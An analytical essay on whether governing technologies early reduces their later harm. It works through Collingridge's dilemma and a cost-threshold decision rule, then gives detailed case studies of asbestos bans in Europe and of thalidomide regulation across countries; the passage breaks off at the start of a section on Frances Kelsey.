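# Does governing a technology early reduce its later harm? The argument and the record

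## The claim that acting early lowers a technology's risk, and how to test it

Societies handle the hazards of new technologies through governance, meaning the laws, regulations, professional rules, funding conditions and agreements that steer how people develop and use a technology. Many writers on technology policy hold that a hazard does far less harm if a government controls it early than if control comes after decades of free use. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, gives the timing of regulation as much weight as its content, because market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine make some courses hard or impossible to reverse. The idea bears on asbestos, thalidomide, recombinant DNA (genes that researchers splice from one organism into another), CFCs (refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy ozone), genetically modified crops, social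 media and artificial intelligence. People usually state this intuitive idea so vaguely that almost any episode could confirm it.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Severity is the total harm that results, measured in deaths, illness, money or environmental damage. It depends on the hazard itself, on exposure (which people and assets the hazard can reach) and on vulnerability (how easily it hurts them). A toxic mineral is equally toxic in a sealed mine and in a school ceiling, but the severity is far greater in the school because more people are exposed. Governance mostly changes how many people are exposed to a substance and rarely makes the substance less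 toxic. Since the number of people exposed tends to grow as a technology spreads, the date of control could plausibly matter.

### Timing as a moderating variable

Suppose a severe hazard does 100 units of harm if control comes late and 20 if it comes early, while a mild hazard does 10 units late and 8 early. The gap between the two hazards is 90 units under late control and 12 under early control. Timing is therefore a moderating variable, or moderator, because it changes how strongly the hazard's severity affects the harm. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) gives the standard definition of a moderator as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between a predictor and an outcome. A mediator, by contrast, carries an effect from cause to outcome. Exposure is a mediator here, since early control reduces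 deaths by reducing exposure.

As a regression, the claim takes this form:

Severity = b0 + b1 × Hazard + b2 × Early + b3 × (Hazard × Early) + error

With hazard coded 1 for severe and 0 for mild, and control coded 1 for early and 0 for late, the four figures above give b0 = 10, b1 = 90, b2 = −2 and b3 = −78. If early governance weakens the link between hazard and severity, the interaction coefficient, b3, must be negative. (It would be positive if control were measured in years of delay instead.) A negative b2 alone would support only the weaker claim that early control reduces harm by the same amount, say five units, for every hazard. That would leave the link between hazard and severity unchanged, and a regulator short of staff would have no reason to start with the dangerous cases.

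It also matters whether timing changes the effect of governance gradually or in a step, a distinction Baron and Kenny draw between moderators. In a step, little changes up to some point and a great deal changes there. If timing works this way, the last year before a technology takes hold would matter more for governance than the ten years after it. But an analyst can only test for a step by knowing in advance where it falls. Baron and Kenny complain that theories in social psychology are seldom precise enough for this, and theories of technology are no more precise.

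Whether timing moderates harm can also depend on the units used. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, treat interaction as a failure of separate effects to add up, and they point out that a change of scale can sometimes remove it. If early control cut every hazard's harm by 80 percent, from 100 to 20 and from 10 to 2, timing would moderate strongly in units of harm, since it would avert 80 in one case and 8 in the other, but it would not moderate at all in proportions. One of their real examples involves asbestos. Compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, current smokers had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, exposed non-smokers 10.2 times and exposed smokers 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate risks gives about 221, far above the observed 43.1, while adding them gives 30.9, which is compatible with the data. So whether the two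 causes act independently or dampen each other depends on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox suggest that absolute risk may be more useful for public health because it translates into numbers of people. Severity is a total, so absolute harm is the natural scale here as well.

### Collingridge's dilemma

If timing does moderate harm in this way, regulators should spend their early effort on the severe hazards, but these are hard to identify. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, made this problem the centre of his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowledge of the harm, present or future, and a workable way to alter the technology to prevent it. These two conditions seldom hold together.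 Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it. Later, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car, whose design and use were still open in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time he wrote, the damage was obvious but very hard to reduce.

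Entrenchment is the process by which investment, habits and interests make a technology hard to change. Collingridge traces it mainly to interdependence: other technologies adjust to the first, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they read the book, and they recover several further obstacles from his work. Competing firms or nations race to perfect the same design and stop looking at others. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of one dominant authority on environmental lead established an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. Scale also slows correction. When a technology has long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, mistakes take years to appear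 and are very expensive to undo.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast high growth in demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears correct. Parson adds a political mechanism in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it. Legal institutions are also slow even without opposition, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says this "pacing problem" compounds the dilemma.

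Taken literally, the dilemma implies that trying to control technology is hopeless, and Parson thinks experience since the 1970s plainly refutes that strong reading. A new machine may cause harm by well-understood means, such as burning fuel, so that the harm can be understood from the start, though how far this holds depends on the type of risk. Late control can also succeed. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But Parson adds that this pattern counts as a success only if the environment suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime.

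Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, rather than simply to regulate early. He called this property corrigibility. A government that builds many small power stations, for instance, can change its plans more easily than one that builds a few giant ones, though it loses some economies of scale. Governments can adopt this policy before anyone has identified a hazard, because its purpose is to keep the technology controllable.

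### Four meanings of "early"

People who agree that governments should act early may mean different dates. Suppose a building material goes on sale in year 0, and a physician publishes the first credible warning in year 15. By year 25 the material is in most new buildings, and by year 30 building codes, factories and trades depend on it. The disease it causes takes decades to develop, so most of the deaths come after year 50. A ban in year 40 would be late if judged by the date of the warning, of widespread use or of dependence on the material, but early if judged by when most of the deaths occur.

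Unless otherwise noted, early governance here means binding control before a technology is in wide use. This is the clearest standard because sales and production figures can show when wide use began. It can still mislead, because a product that few people use may already have a powerful industry behind it, while millions may use a product they could easily give up.

Defining "early" as "before entrenchment" is closer to Collingridge's argument, since he worried about the difficulty of changing course. But the claim becomes circular if the only sign of entrenchment is that control proved difficult, because early control is then easier by definition. A fair test needs an independent measure of entrenchment, such as sunk investment or the price of substitutes.

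"Before the first credible warning" is the hardest standard to meet. Nobody can act on a specific danger that nobody suspects, so only general rules qualify, such as a duty to test every product of a certain kind before sale. Historians also have to decide which warning was credible at the time, which is difficult once they know which one was right.

Defining "early" as "before most of the harm" makes the claim almost too easy to confirm, because acting while most of the damage lies ahead always leaves more damage to prevent. Where illness follows exposure by decades, this definition can also make a slow government look early, because the deaths its delay made unavoidable have not yet happened.

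### When early control is worth its cost

Early control might reduce harm and still be a bad bargain. Let p be the probability that a suspected hazard is real. Early control costs Ce whether or not the hazard exists, and if it does exist, damage De gets through anyway. The expected loss from acting early is therefore Ce + p × De. A regulator who waits learns the truth. If there was no hazard, waiting has cost nothing. If there was one, society pays Cl for late control and suffers damage Dl, so the expected loss from waiting is p × (Cl + Dl). Early control is the better choice when

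Ce + p × De < p × (Cl + Dl), or, rearranged, p > Ce / (Cl + Dl − De)

With Ce at 10, Cl at 40, Dl at 100 and De at 20, the threshold is 10/120, or about 8 percent. If the hazard has a 5 percent chance of being real, the expected loss is 11 from acting early and 7 from waiting. At 20 percent, the expected losses are 14 and 28. A regulator who acted early on every hazard with a 10 percent chance of being real would be wrong nine times in ten, but would still have a lower expected loss than one who waited. A false positive, meaning regulation of a risk that proves not to exist, therefore does not by itself show that the decision was bad.

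As a technology becomes more entrenched, Cl and Dl both increase, which lowers the threshold. Other changes move the threshold just as much.

| Change to the example | Threshold for acting early |
|---|---|
| No change | 8% |
| Control also forgoes benefits worth 50, so Ce is 60 | 50% |
| Late control is cheap and works well (Cl 15, Dl 30) | 40% |
| Early control leaks badly (De 90) | 20% |
| Regulators lift the control if the hazard proves unreal, which cuts its cost in that case to 4 | 3.5% |
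| Waiting reveals a real hazard only half the time, and an undetected one does 300 of damage | 5% |

The row on forgone benefits deserves the most attention. Ce must include everything society gives up, such as medicines that never reach patients and safer products that nobody develops. Counting only compliance costs would make Ce look small in nearly every case. If Ce exceeds Cl + Dl − De, no probability is high enough to justify acting early.

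The rule also assumes that the hazard is either real or not, that lives, money and ecosystems can be measured on one scale, and that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. It leaves out discounting, which would favour waiting because the costs of acting late fall in the future. Someone who thinks catastrophes are disproportionately bad can enter larger figures for damage, but raising p for the same reason would count that concern twice.

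Collingridge would have refused to estimate p. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, with no basis for probabilities. Croy objects that this undercuts Collingridge's own remedy, corrigibility. Corrigibility costs money, and without some estimate of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, nobody can say how much to spend on it. Croy's view, surely the more workable one, is that most technologies lie between ignorance and knowledge. For example, the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. The threshold form helps a little, since a regulator needs to know only whether p is above or below 8 percent.

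### The case for waiting

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the habit of prevention in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, so requiring guarantees before any trial would stop people from trying anything new. He thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement. He also argued that proving no harm will occur is hugely expensive, because conceivable harms are endless, and that money spent guarding against all of them is unavailable when an unforeseen one occurs. He preferred resilience, his term for the capacity to recover from trouble after it occurs, and would have reserved anticipation for the most likely or most dangerous risks.

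Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory. The review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) quotes the book's criterion of choice as "net benefit" rather than "no harm". It reports that Wildavsky favoured anticipation only where people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. In terms of the decision rule, he claimed that Ce is larger than regulators admit and that Dl is smaller, because a rich and adaptable society copes.

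Trial and error sometimes does lower risk, but it needs errors that show up soon, can be traced to their cause, and leave something to recover. A disease with a latency of thirty years doesn't meet the first condition. Short calls Wildavsky's preference for resilience questionable at best and dangerous at worst, partly because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. He also notes that scientists discovered many "new" hazards through monitoring that activist governments paid for. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, accepts most of the argument but thinks anticipation is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and that general emergency capacity is the better investment for unfamiliar ones. Wildavsky himself was less absolute than his slogans. In the 1979 letter he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened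 to dominate the energy industry, which is close to Collingridge's worry about dependence on a single technology.

Economists state the argument more exactly in terms of option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps other choices open while information is still coming in. Waiting to regulate keeps open the option of never regulating, and the decision rule already includes that value. But if use of the technology is irreversible, restraint has option value too. It also matters where the information comes from. The rule assumes that the truth emerges with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by waiting from learning by doing, since some effects appear only after enough years and others only when people use a technology at scale.

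Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator resets each period as evidence comes in, gives society the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know or want. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The result relies on the demanding assumptions that the regulator starts with some probability of harm and can enforce the cap. Still, it offers an alternative to choosing between controlling a technology now and waiting for proof. A ban prevents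 people from learning through use, while unrestricted use allows that learning but risks harm that can't be undone. Slow expansion lets people learn some of the same things with less risk.

### Why history is a hard test

Comparing harm in places that acted early and places that acted late can be misleading, because the places with the worst exposure often act first. Suppose a heavily exposed country would suffer 100 units of harm without early control, but acts early and suffers 60, while a lightly exposed neighbour acts ten years later and suffers 25. Early control averted 40 units, yet the country that acted early still suffered more than twice as much harm as its neighbour. Baron and Kenny advise that a moderator should ideally be uncorrelated with both the predictor and the outcome, and the date of regulation is usually correlated with both. The bias can also favour early action, since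 countries with capable inspectors and good hospitals may regulate sooner and would have lost fewer people regardless. Differences in record-keeping also distort the comparison, because a government that takes a hazard seriously counts its victims and so records more of them.

Nobody can list the people whom a precaution saved, so any figure for prevented harm depends on an estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. Parson warns that a low death toll does not prove good management, especially for rare and enormous risks. He gives the example of the particle colliders at Brookhaven in the United States and CERN near Geneva, where a few experts feared that collisions might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Other experts assessed the danger, the experiments went ahead and nothing happened. That may show that the assessment was sound, but it is equally consistent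 with a reckless gamble that succeeded or a danger that never existed. Wildavsky's side of the argument has the same problem, since nobody can list the inventions that a precaution prevented.

The choice of cases also matters, because famous histories of regulation tend to concern hazards that turned out to be real, for which p is 1 in hindsight. In the worked example, early control then beats waiting whenever it costs less than 120, which is an easy test to pass. The officials who made the decision did not know that p was 1. Judging them fairly requires reconstructing what the evidence supported at the time and including false alarms, many of which left little record because nothing followed.

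Seven technologies are also too few to settle the matter statistically, because the regression has four coefficients and the cases differ in almost everything besides timing, including whether the harm comes from a product itself, from how people behave with it, or from damage that builds up in the environment. It is more informative to hold the hazard constant by comparing the same substance under different rules in neighbouring countries, or one country before and after a rule, with some explanation of why the dates differed. Even then, claims about causes call for great caution, as Berrington de González and Cox say of observational studies in general.

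## Asbestos: bans that came decades after the first warnings

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that are durable and resist heat, so manufacturers put them into insulation, cement, roofing and brake linings. Inhaling the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after a government inspector first reported that the dust was injuring workers.

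### The warnings and the responses

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos among the dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers", and a government doctor who examined the dust under a microscope saw sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg recount what followed in *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency. In 1899 a London physician, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with diseased lungs who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked the man's story. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

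The industry was still tiny, with world production of about 20,000 tons in 1900, against one million in 1950 and five million around 1975, according to *Incidence, mortality and survival in malignant pleural mesothelioma before and after asbestos* (Hemminki, Försti and colleagues, 2021). Strict control in 1906 would therefore have been early by almost any standard. But the evidence was thin, and Deane herself wrote that reliable mortality statistics for a given factory were almost impossible to obtain. Gee and Greenberg answer that officials could have started long-term surveys of workers' health and dust exposure, which would have helped strengthen the case for tighter controls. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They lost only some premiums by refusing, so they could act on weaker evidence than a government that risked shutting an industry.

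In 1930 the British medical inspector Merewether and factory inspector Price published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis in about a quarter. Nobody who had worked for less than four years had the disease, but 66 percent of those with 20 years or more did. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out workers who had quit because of illness. In 1931 the government responded with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation.

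Britain's 1931 rules arguably count as early governance, if that means binding control before wide use, because most of the country's industrial use of asbestos came between 1950 and 1980. But inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and others who used the finished products often breathed more dust than factory workers. Early rules could not protect workers unless they reduced the dust in the air. Asbestos in Britain is therefore a case of fairly early action done badly, as well as the case of late action that people usually cite.

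Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. Germany began compensating workers for asbestos lung cancer in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result.

In 1960 a team in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma from the asbestos mining areas and found past exposure in all but two. Some of the victims had only played on waste dumps as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough. Two studies presented in New York in 1964 persuaded most experts that asbestos was the cause. For one, Irving Selikoff used trade union records because a manufacturer had refused him access to its own. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and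 their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. For the other, Newhouse examined 76 mesothelioma cases in London. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

Britain did not update its rules until 1969, and the new dust limit took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one in ten workers exposed to dust at that limit would get asbestosis. Iceland banned asbestos in 1983, the Netherlands in 1993 and France in 1997, and the European Union required all its members to do so by 2005.

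Bans were delayed partly because asbestos was already entrenched. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* said it would be "ludicrous to outlaw this valuable and often irreplaceable material", and asbestos was useful for fire protection, energy saving and brakes. Gee and Greenberg doubt that it was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s. They spread slowly because asbestos cartels obstructed them and the price of asbestos included almost none of the cost of the illness it caused.

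### How a latency of 40 years hides the danger

Gee and Greenberg put the latency, the time between first exposure and disease, at about 40 years on average for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. Suppose an industry takes on 1,000 new workers every year from 1950, and 50 from each year's intake die of mesothelioma exactly 40 years after they start. At the end of 1989 none of them has died of it, but 2,000 of those already exposed will. If the government bans the material in 1990, as soon as the deaths begin, 50 people a year will still die until 2029, so someone who checked the figures in 2010 would conclude that the ban had achieved nothing.

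The latency of asbestos disease varies, so a few people fall ill early and provide a warning. Even then the evidence is always out of date, a problem Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories tend to become less dusty over time, so by the time researchers can measure a cancer risk, it reflects the conditions of decades ago. A manager can then say that today's lower dust levels are safe, and nobody can refute this for another 20 to 40 years. Murray made roughly this argument in 1906. In 1964 a study of the regulated areas of the Rochdale factory suggested that the special hazards of the work might have disappeared, although few workers had yet spent long enough under the new conditions for cancer to develop.

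Healthy survivors also made the danger easier to dismiss. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party after 20 or 30 years in the factory, a group that excluded everyone who had died.

Asbestosis was easier to spot than the cancers that asbestos causes, and Gee and Greenberg argue that firm action against it would have reduced those cancers before anyone knew about them. This is one of the better arguments for early control, because a measure against dust can also prevent diseases that nobody has yet discovered. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because mesothelioma can follow brief exposure, and a limit strict enough to prevent asbestosis might still have left many people at risk.

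### What a Dutch ban in 1965 might have saved

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay comes from a 1999 study by Heerings for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg report. It compared the Dutch asbestos ban of 1993 with a hypothetical ban in 1965. The Dutch ministry responsible for health expected 52,600 victims and costs of 67 billion guilders between 1969 and 2030. According to the study, the earlier ban would have spared some 34,000 of those victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace campaigns on toxic substances and had an interest in a large figure, but the reliability of the estimate depends more on its assumptions than on who sponsored it.

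The total looks too high. *Update of predictions of mortality from pleural mesothelioma in the Netherlands* (Segura, Burdorf and Looman, 2003) reports 5,526 deaths from mesothelioma of the chest lining in 1969–98 and forecasts about 13,200 more for 2000–28. Adding the missing years brings the total to slightly under 20,000. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, and UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), a summary of British official figures, gives about one asbestos lung cancer death for each mesothelioma death. Doubling the Dutch figure to include lung cancer gives fewer than 40,000 deaths.

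Forecasts made in the 1990s were much higher. Segura and colleagues found that five more years of data cut the expected deaths among men by 44 percent. Doubling the older forecast in the same way gives about 57,000, and the ministry may have relied on a similar forecast. Ruers (2025), in *Asbest doodt. Nog steeds*, gives a still lower count of more than 16,000 Dutch deaths so far and about 10,000 people in whom the disease is latent. Ruers has represented asbestos victims since the late 1980s and has no obvious reason to understate the numbers, although some counts of "victims" include people who fall ill and survive.

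The estimated share of people a 1965 ban would have saved also looks too high. A ban could have saved 34,000 of 52,600 people only if exposure after 1965 accounted for almost two thirds of the harm up to 2030. Yet Burdorf, Dahhan and Swuste found that most of the Dutch patients they studied were first exposed to asbestos before 1960. Earlier exposure also carries more risk. *The European mesothelioma epidemic* reports that incidence rises with roughly the third power of the time since first exposure, even long after exposure ends. In 2000, a dose from 1950 would therefore carry (50/30)³, or about 4.6 times, the risk of an equal dose from 1970. A 1965 ban could not have prevented the 1950 dose or removed the asbestos already in Dutch walls and ships.

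Comparing against 1993 is also misleading. Segura and colleagues note that Dutch preventive measures began in the mid-1970s and that little asbestos was in use after 1984. The 28 years before 1993 therefore include only about 20 years of substantial use, and the ban mostly formalized a change that had already happened.

Even if the true total was 40,000 and a 1965 ban would have spared only a third of them, it would still have spared about 13,000 people. The financial saving is harder to judge, because the cost of substitutes has to be subtracted. But by 1965 asbestos was in wide use, and most experts already accepted that it causes mesothelioma. The Dutch estimate therefore measures the losses from ignoring a known hazard, and is little help in deciding whether governments should act on a suspicion, as Britain could have done in 1906.

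### Why countries that banned asbestos first report more deaths

Kameda, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Asbestos*, compared the 53 countries of the World Health Organization's European region and found more asbestos deaths in the countries that adopted bans first, the opposite of what one might expect if bans save lives.

| | Ban by 2000 | Ban in 2001–2013 | No ban by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
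| Number of countries | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Asbestos use, 1920–1970 (kg per person a year) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Asbestos use, 1971–2000 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Asbestos use, 2001–2012 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Countries reporting mesothelioma deaths | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Mesothelioma deaths per million people a year, adjusted for age | 9.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The deaths occurred between 1994 and 2010, so most were caused by asbestos dust that people breathed before any country had a ban. Past use explains the gap between the early-ban and late-ban countries almost exactly. The early-ban countries had used 2.4 times as much asbestos per person up to 1970, and they later had 2.5 times the death rate.

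An example shows how this can make a ban look harmful. Suppose each kilogram of yearly use per person leads to 7.6 deaths per million a year 35 years later, which is about the ratio in the first two columns. One country uses 1.2 kg per person and bans asbestos in 1985. Its neighbour uses 0.5 kg and continues until 2005. In 2010 the first country has about 9 deaths per million and the second about 4, so the earlier ban appears to go with more than twice the death rate. After 2020 the first country's rate falls towards zero, while its neighbour's stays near 4 until 2040. Iceland comes close to this pattern. It was among the first countries to ban asbestos and has the highest mesothelioma rate in the European data, at 24.6 per million.

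The countries without bans had used the most asbestos of all, so past use cannot explain the last column. At the same ratio they should have about 14 deaths per million instead of 3.2. The problem is missing reports, since only six of the 19 countries sent mesothelioma figures to the World Health Organization, and those six recorded just 123 deaths. Kazakhstan and Russia, which account for most of the group's use, sent none. The high figure for use and the low figure for deaths therefore describe largely different countries. Kameda and colleagues also suspect that doctors in this group miss many cases, because only five of the 19 countries have health systems ranked in the top third of the world, compared with all 17 early-ban countries.

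### Whether the bans caused the fall in use

Asbestos use is a better measure of the bans' effect in this period. *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use* (Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2008) grouped countries by whether they had adopted a ban by 1995, in 1996–2006 or not at all. Between 1983 and 1995, use fell each year by 8.3 percent of its starting level in the early-ban group, 4.1 percent in the late-ban group and 5.2 percent in the countries without bans. At that rate, use in the early-ban group had almost ended by 1995. When the late-ban countries adopted bans, their use fell 2.2 times as fast as in the countries that had none.

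But asbestos use had usually peaked by 1980, before the earliest bans. Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the downturn was not a direct result of the bans, and point to earlier restrictions, economic pressures and growing awareness of the disease. The United States is the clearest example. American use peaked in 1950 at 4.2 kg per person and had fallen by more than 99 percent by 2003 amid health worries and lawsuits, although a court had overturned most of the national ban in 1991. That decline took half a century, however. Falling use may also lead to bans, because a government can more easily outlaw a product when its industry is already shrinking.

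The link between asbestos use and deaths is firmer. Nishikawa and colleagues compared the change in each country's asbestos use between the early 1970s and the early 1980s with its trend in men's mesothelioma deaths in 1996–2005. The change in use accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries (an adjusted R-squared of 0.47). That figure probably overstates the relationship, because it was the best result among the many periods they tried. The gap between use and deaths in that model is also only 22.5 years, which is short for mesothelioma, and the data do not distinguish between types of asbestos fibre.

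In *Explaining differences in incidence rates of pleural mesothelioma*, Burdorf, Järvholm and Englund compare Sweden, which responded early to asbestos, with the Netherlands, which has one of the highest rates of the disease in Western Europe. Data from Kameda and colleagues show that Sweden used more asbestos per person than the Netherlands up to 1970 (1.20 kg a year against 0.84) and less afterwards (0.51 against 0.87). The Dutch death rate is about twice Sweden's, at 15.9 per million against 7.7. Sweden's early cuts may explain some of this gap, but most people who died by 2010 had breathed the dust before those cuts could have much effect, so the kind of fibre and the way people worked with it probably matter too.

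### Generations that started work before and after the restrictions

Total deaths respond slowly to a ban because they include both people who worked with asbestos for decades and people who had little contact with it. Comparing people by birth year helps separate the two groups. *Emerging evidence that the ban on asbestos use is reducing the occurrence* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2015) compared Swedes born in 1955–79, who started work after asbestos use began to fall in the mid-1970s, with Swedes born in 1940–49. The younger men's risk of mesothelioma of the chest lining was 0.16 times the older men's, and the younger women's was 0.47 times the older women's. Atlas of Science's summary for general readers, *Ban of asbestos has saved lives*, reports that the younger generation had 35 cases between 1988 and 2012, compared with about 155 expected at the older generation's risk.

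By 2012, the younger group's lower risk prevented only about 12 cases a year, because its members had not yet turned 57 and mesothelioma mostly develops after that age. The number will grow if the lower risk persists as they get older. This evidence is stronger than the comparisons between countries because it comes from one population tracked in one cancer registry.

Comparing the Nordic countries does not isolate the effect of a ban. Sweden introduced its restrictions in stages between the mid-1970s and 1986, and Hemminki and colleagues report that Swedish consumption had already fallen from 18,646 tons around 1970 to 1,200 in 1980. Sweden's shipyards, which had used a great deal of asbestos, collapsed in the same decade. Mesothelioma rates among Swedish men peaked in the early 1990s. Finland banned asbestos only in 1992 and its rates peaked in 2006, as one would expect if earlier control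 brings an earlier decline. But Norway had practically stopped using asbestos by 1980, and its rates did not peak until 2003, perhaps because its many seafarers continued to live and work on ships full of asbestos.

National death totals are only now starting to fall. In Great Britain, 2,146 people died of mesothelioma in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year in 2011–2020, according to the workplace safety regulator's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (Health and Safety Executive, 2026). More than 70 percent of those who died in 2024 were over 75. Deaths in that age group are still rising, while deaths below 65 are falling. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, and *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* (Sartore, Stoppa and colleagues, 2026) places the country's peak in 2020–24, with 6,740 deaths. Death rates among Italians under 75 have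 already passed their peak.

Some of the latest figures are much bleaker. Takala (2025), in *Latest asbestos deaths and diseases, global, European and country data*, cites an estimate of 233,710 deaths worldwide in 2023 from asbestos at work, including 1,158 in Sweden, and sees no downturn in Swedish deaths four decades after the ban. These numbers come from a statistical model, and most of the deaths are lung cancers that the model attributes to asbestos. They are compatible with the cohort results, because total deaths can keep rising as the most heavily exposed generations age, even if younger people are far safer.

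Britain is a useful check on the Swedish findings because its general ban came late, in 1999. British men born in 1935–39 have among the highest mesothelioma death rates at any given age, and the rates fall with each later cohort, much as in Sweden. HSE cites studies of fibres in people's lungs which indicate that exposure fell rapidly in the 1970s and probably kept falling in the 1980s. Dating British control of asbestos from the ban would therefore place it more than twenty years after exposure began to fall.

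## Thalidomide: approval before sale as an early control

Asbestos diseases develop so slowly that cases from past use can hide the effect of any rule. Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling in late 1957, caused harm within months. A woman who took it between about the third and sixth week of pregnancy risked having a baby with missing or shortened limbs, or with damaged eyes, ears or heart. Within a few years the drug reached many countries with different rules for new medicines, so it comes closer than asbestos to a natural experiment. Early control here means control before anyone may sell the product.

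### The same drug under different rules

According to the *History* published by BfArM, Germany's present drug regulator, a company in West Germany only had to register a new medicine. Grünenthal launched thalidomide after limited animal studies, none of them on pregnant animals, and clinical trials that were not double-blind, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. It became the country's best-selling sedative, with five times the sales of its nearest competitor. Its use for nausea in pregnancy spread in the first half of 1959, according to The Conversation. In Britain, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*, the distributor promoted it as entirely safe for the discomforts of pregnancy.

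| Country | Control on new drugs | Thalidomide on sale | Known affected births |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Registration only | Late 1957 to November 1961 | 2,500 to over 5,000 |
| Britain | No official safety review | April 1958 to late 1961 | About 2,000 |
| Canada | Licence | Until 1962 | At least 56 by mid-1962 |
| United States | Safety review before sale | Never, but doctors gave out samples | About 17 |
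| East Germany | Registration, on the advice of an expert committee | Never | 12 to 80 |

The higher West German figure comes from *Thalidomid-Embryopathie 60 Jahre* (2022), a medical review. Roughly 40 percent of the affected babies died at or soon after birth, and lower counts may leave out some of them. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* puts the number of affected children worldwide at over 10,000, and a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives about 15,000.

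East Germany's central expert committee on medicines rejected thalidomide, and the 2022 review confirms that nobody marketed it there. *Documentation and assessment of adverse drug reactions (ADR)* (Retzar, 2013) describes the committee as a group of clinicians, pharmacologists, pharmacists and industry representatives that had advised on drug registration since 1949. The few East German cases arose because people brought the drug in from the West.

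Canada shows that requiring approval is not enough on its own, because the reviewer may approve a harmful drug. It licensed thalidomide, and pharmacies there kept selling it for months after it was withdrawn in Germany. In 1962, Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* already reported at least 56 affected babies.

At the British rate, one year of thalidomide sales in the United States would have meant roughly 2,500 affected babies. Britain had about 550 affected babies for each year of sale and fewer than a million births a year, while the United States had more than four million. Allowing for the time a new drug's sales take to grow would lower the estimate, but using the higher West German count would double it.

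### What Frances Kelsey knew

Congress began requiring a safety review in 1938, after a liquid medicine poisoned more than 100 people, so the rule that stopped thalidomide was itself a late response to an earlier disaster.

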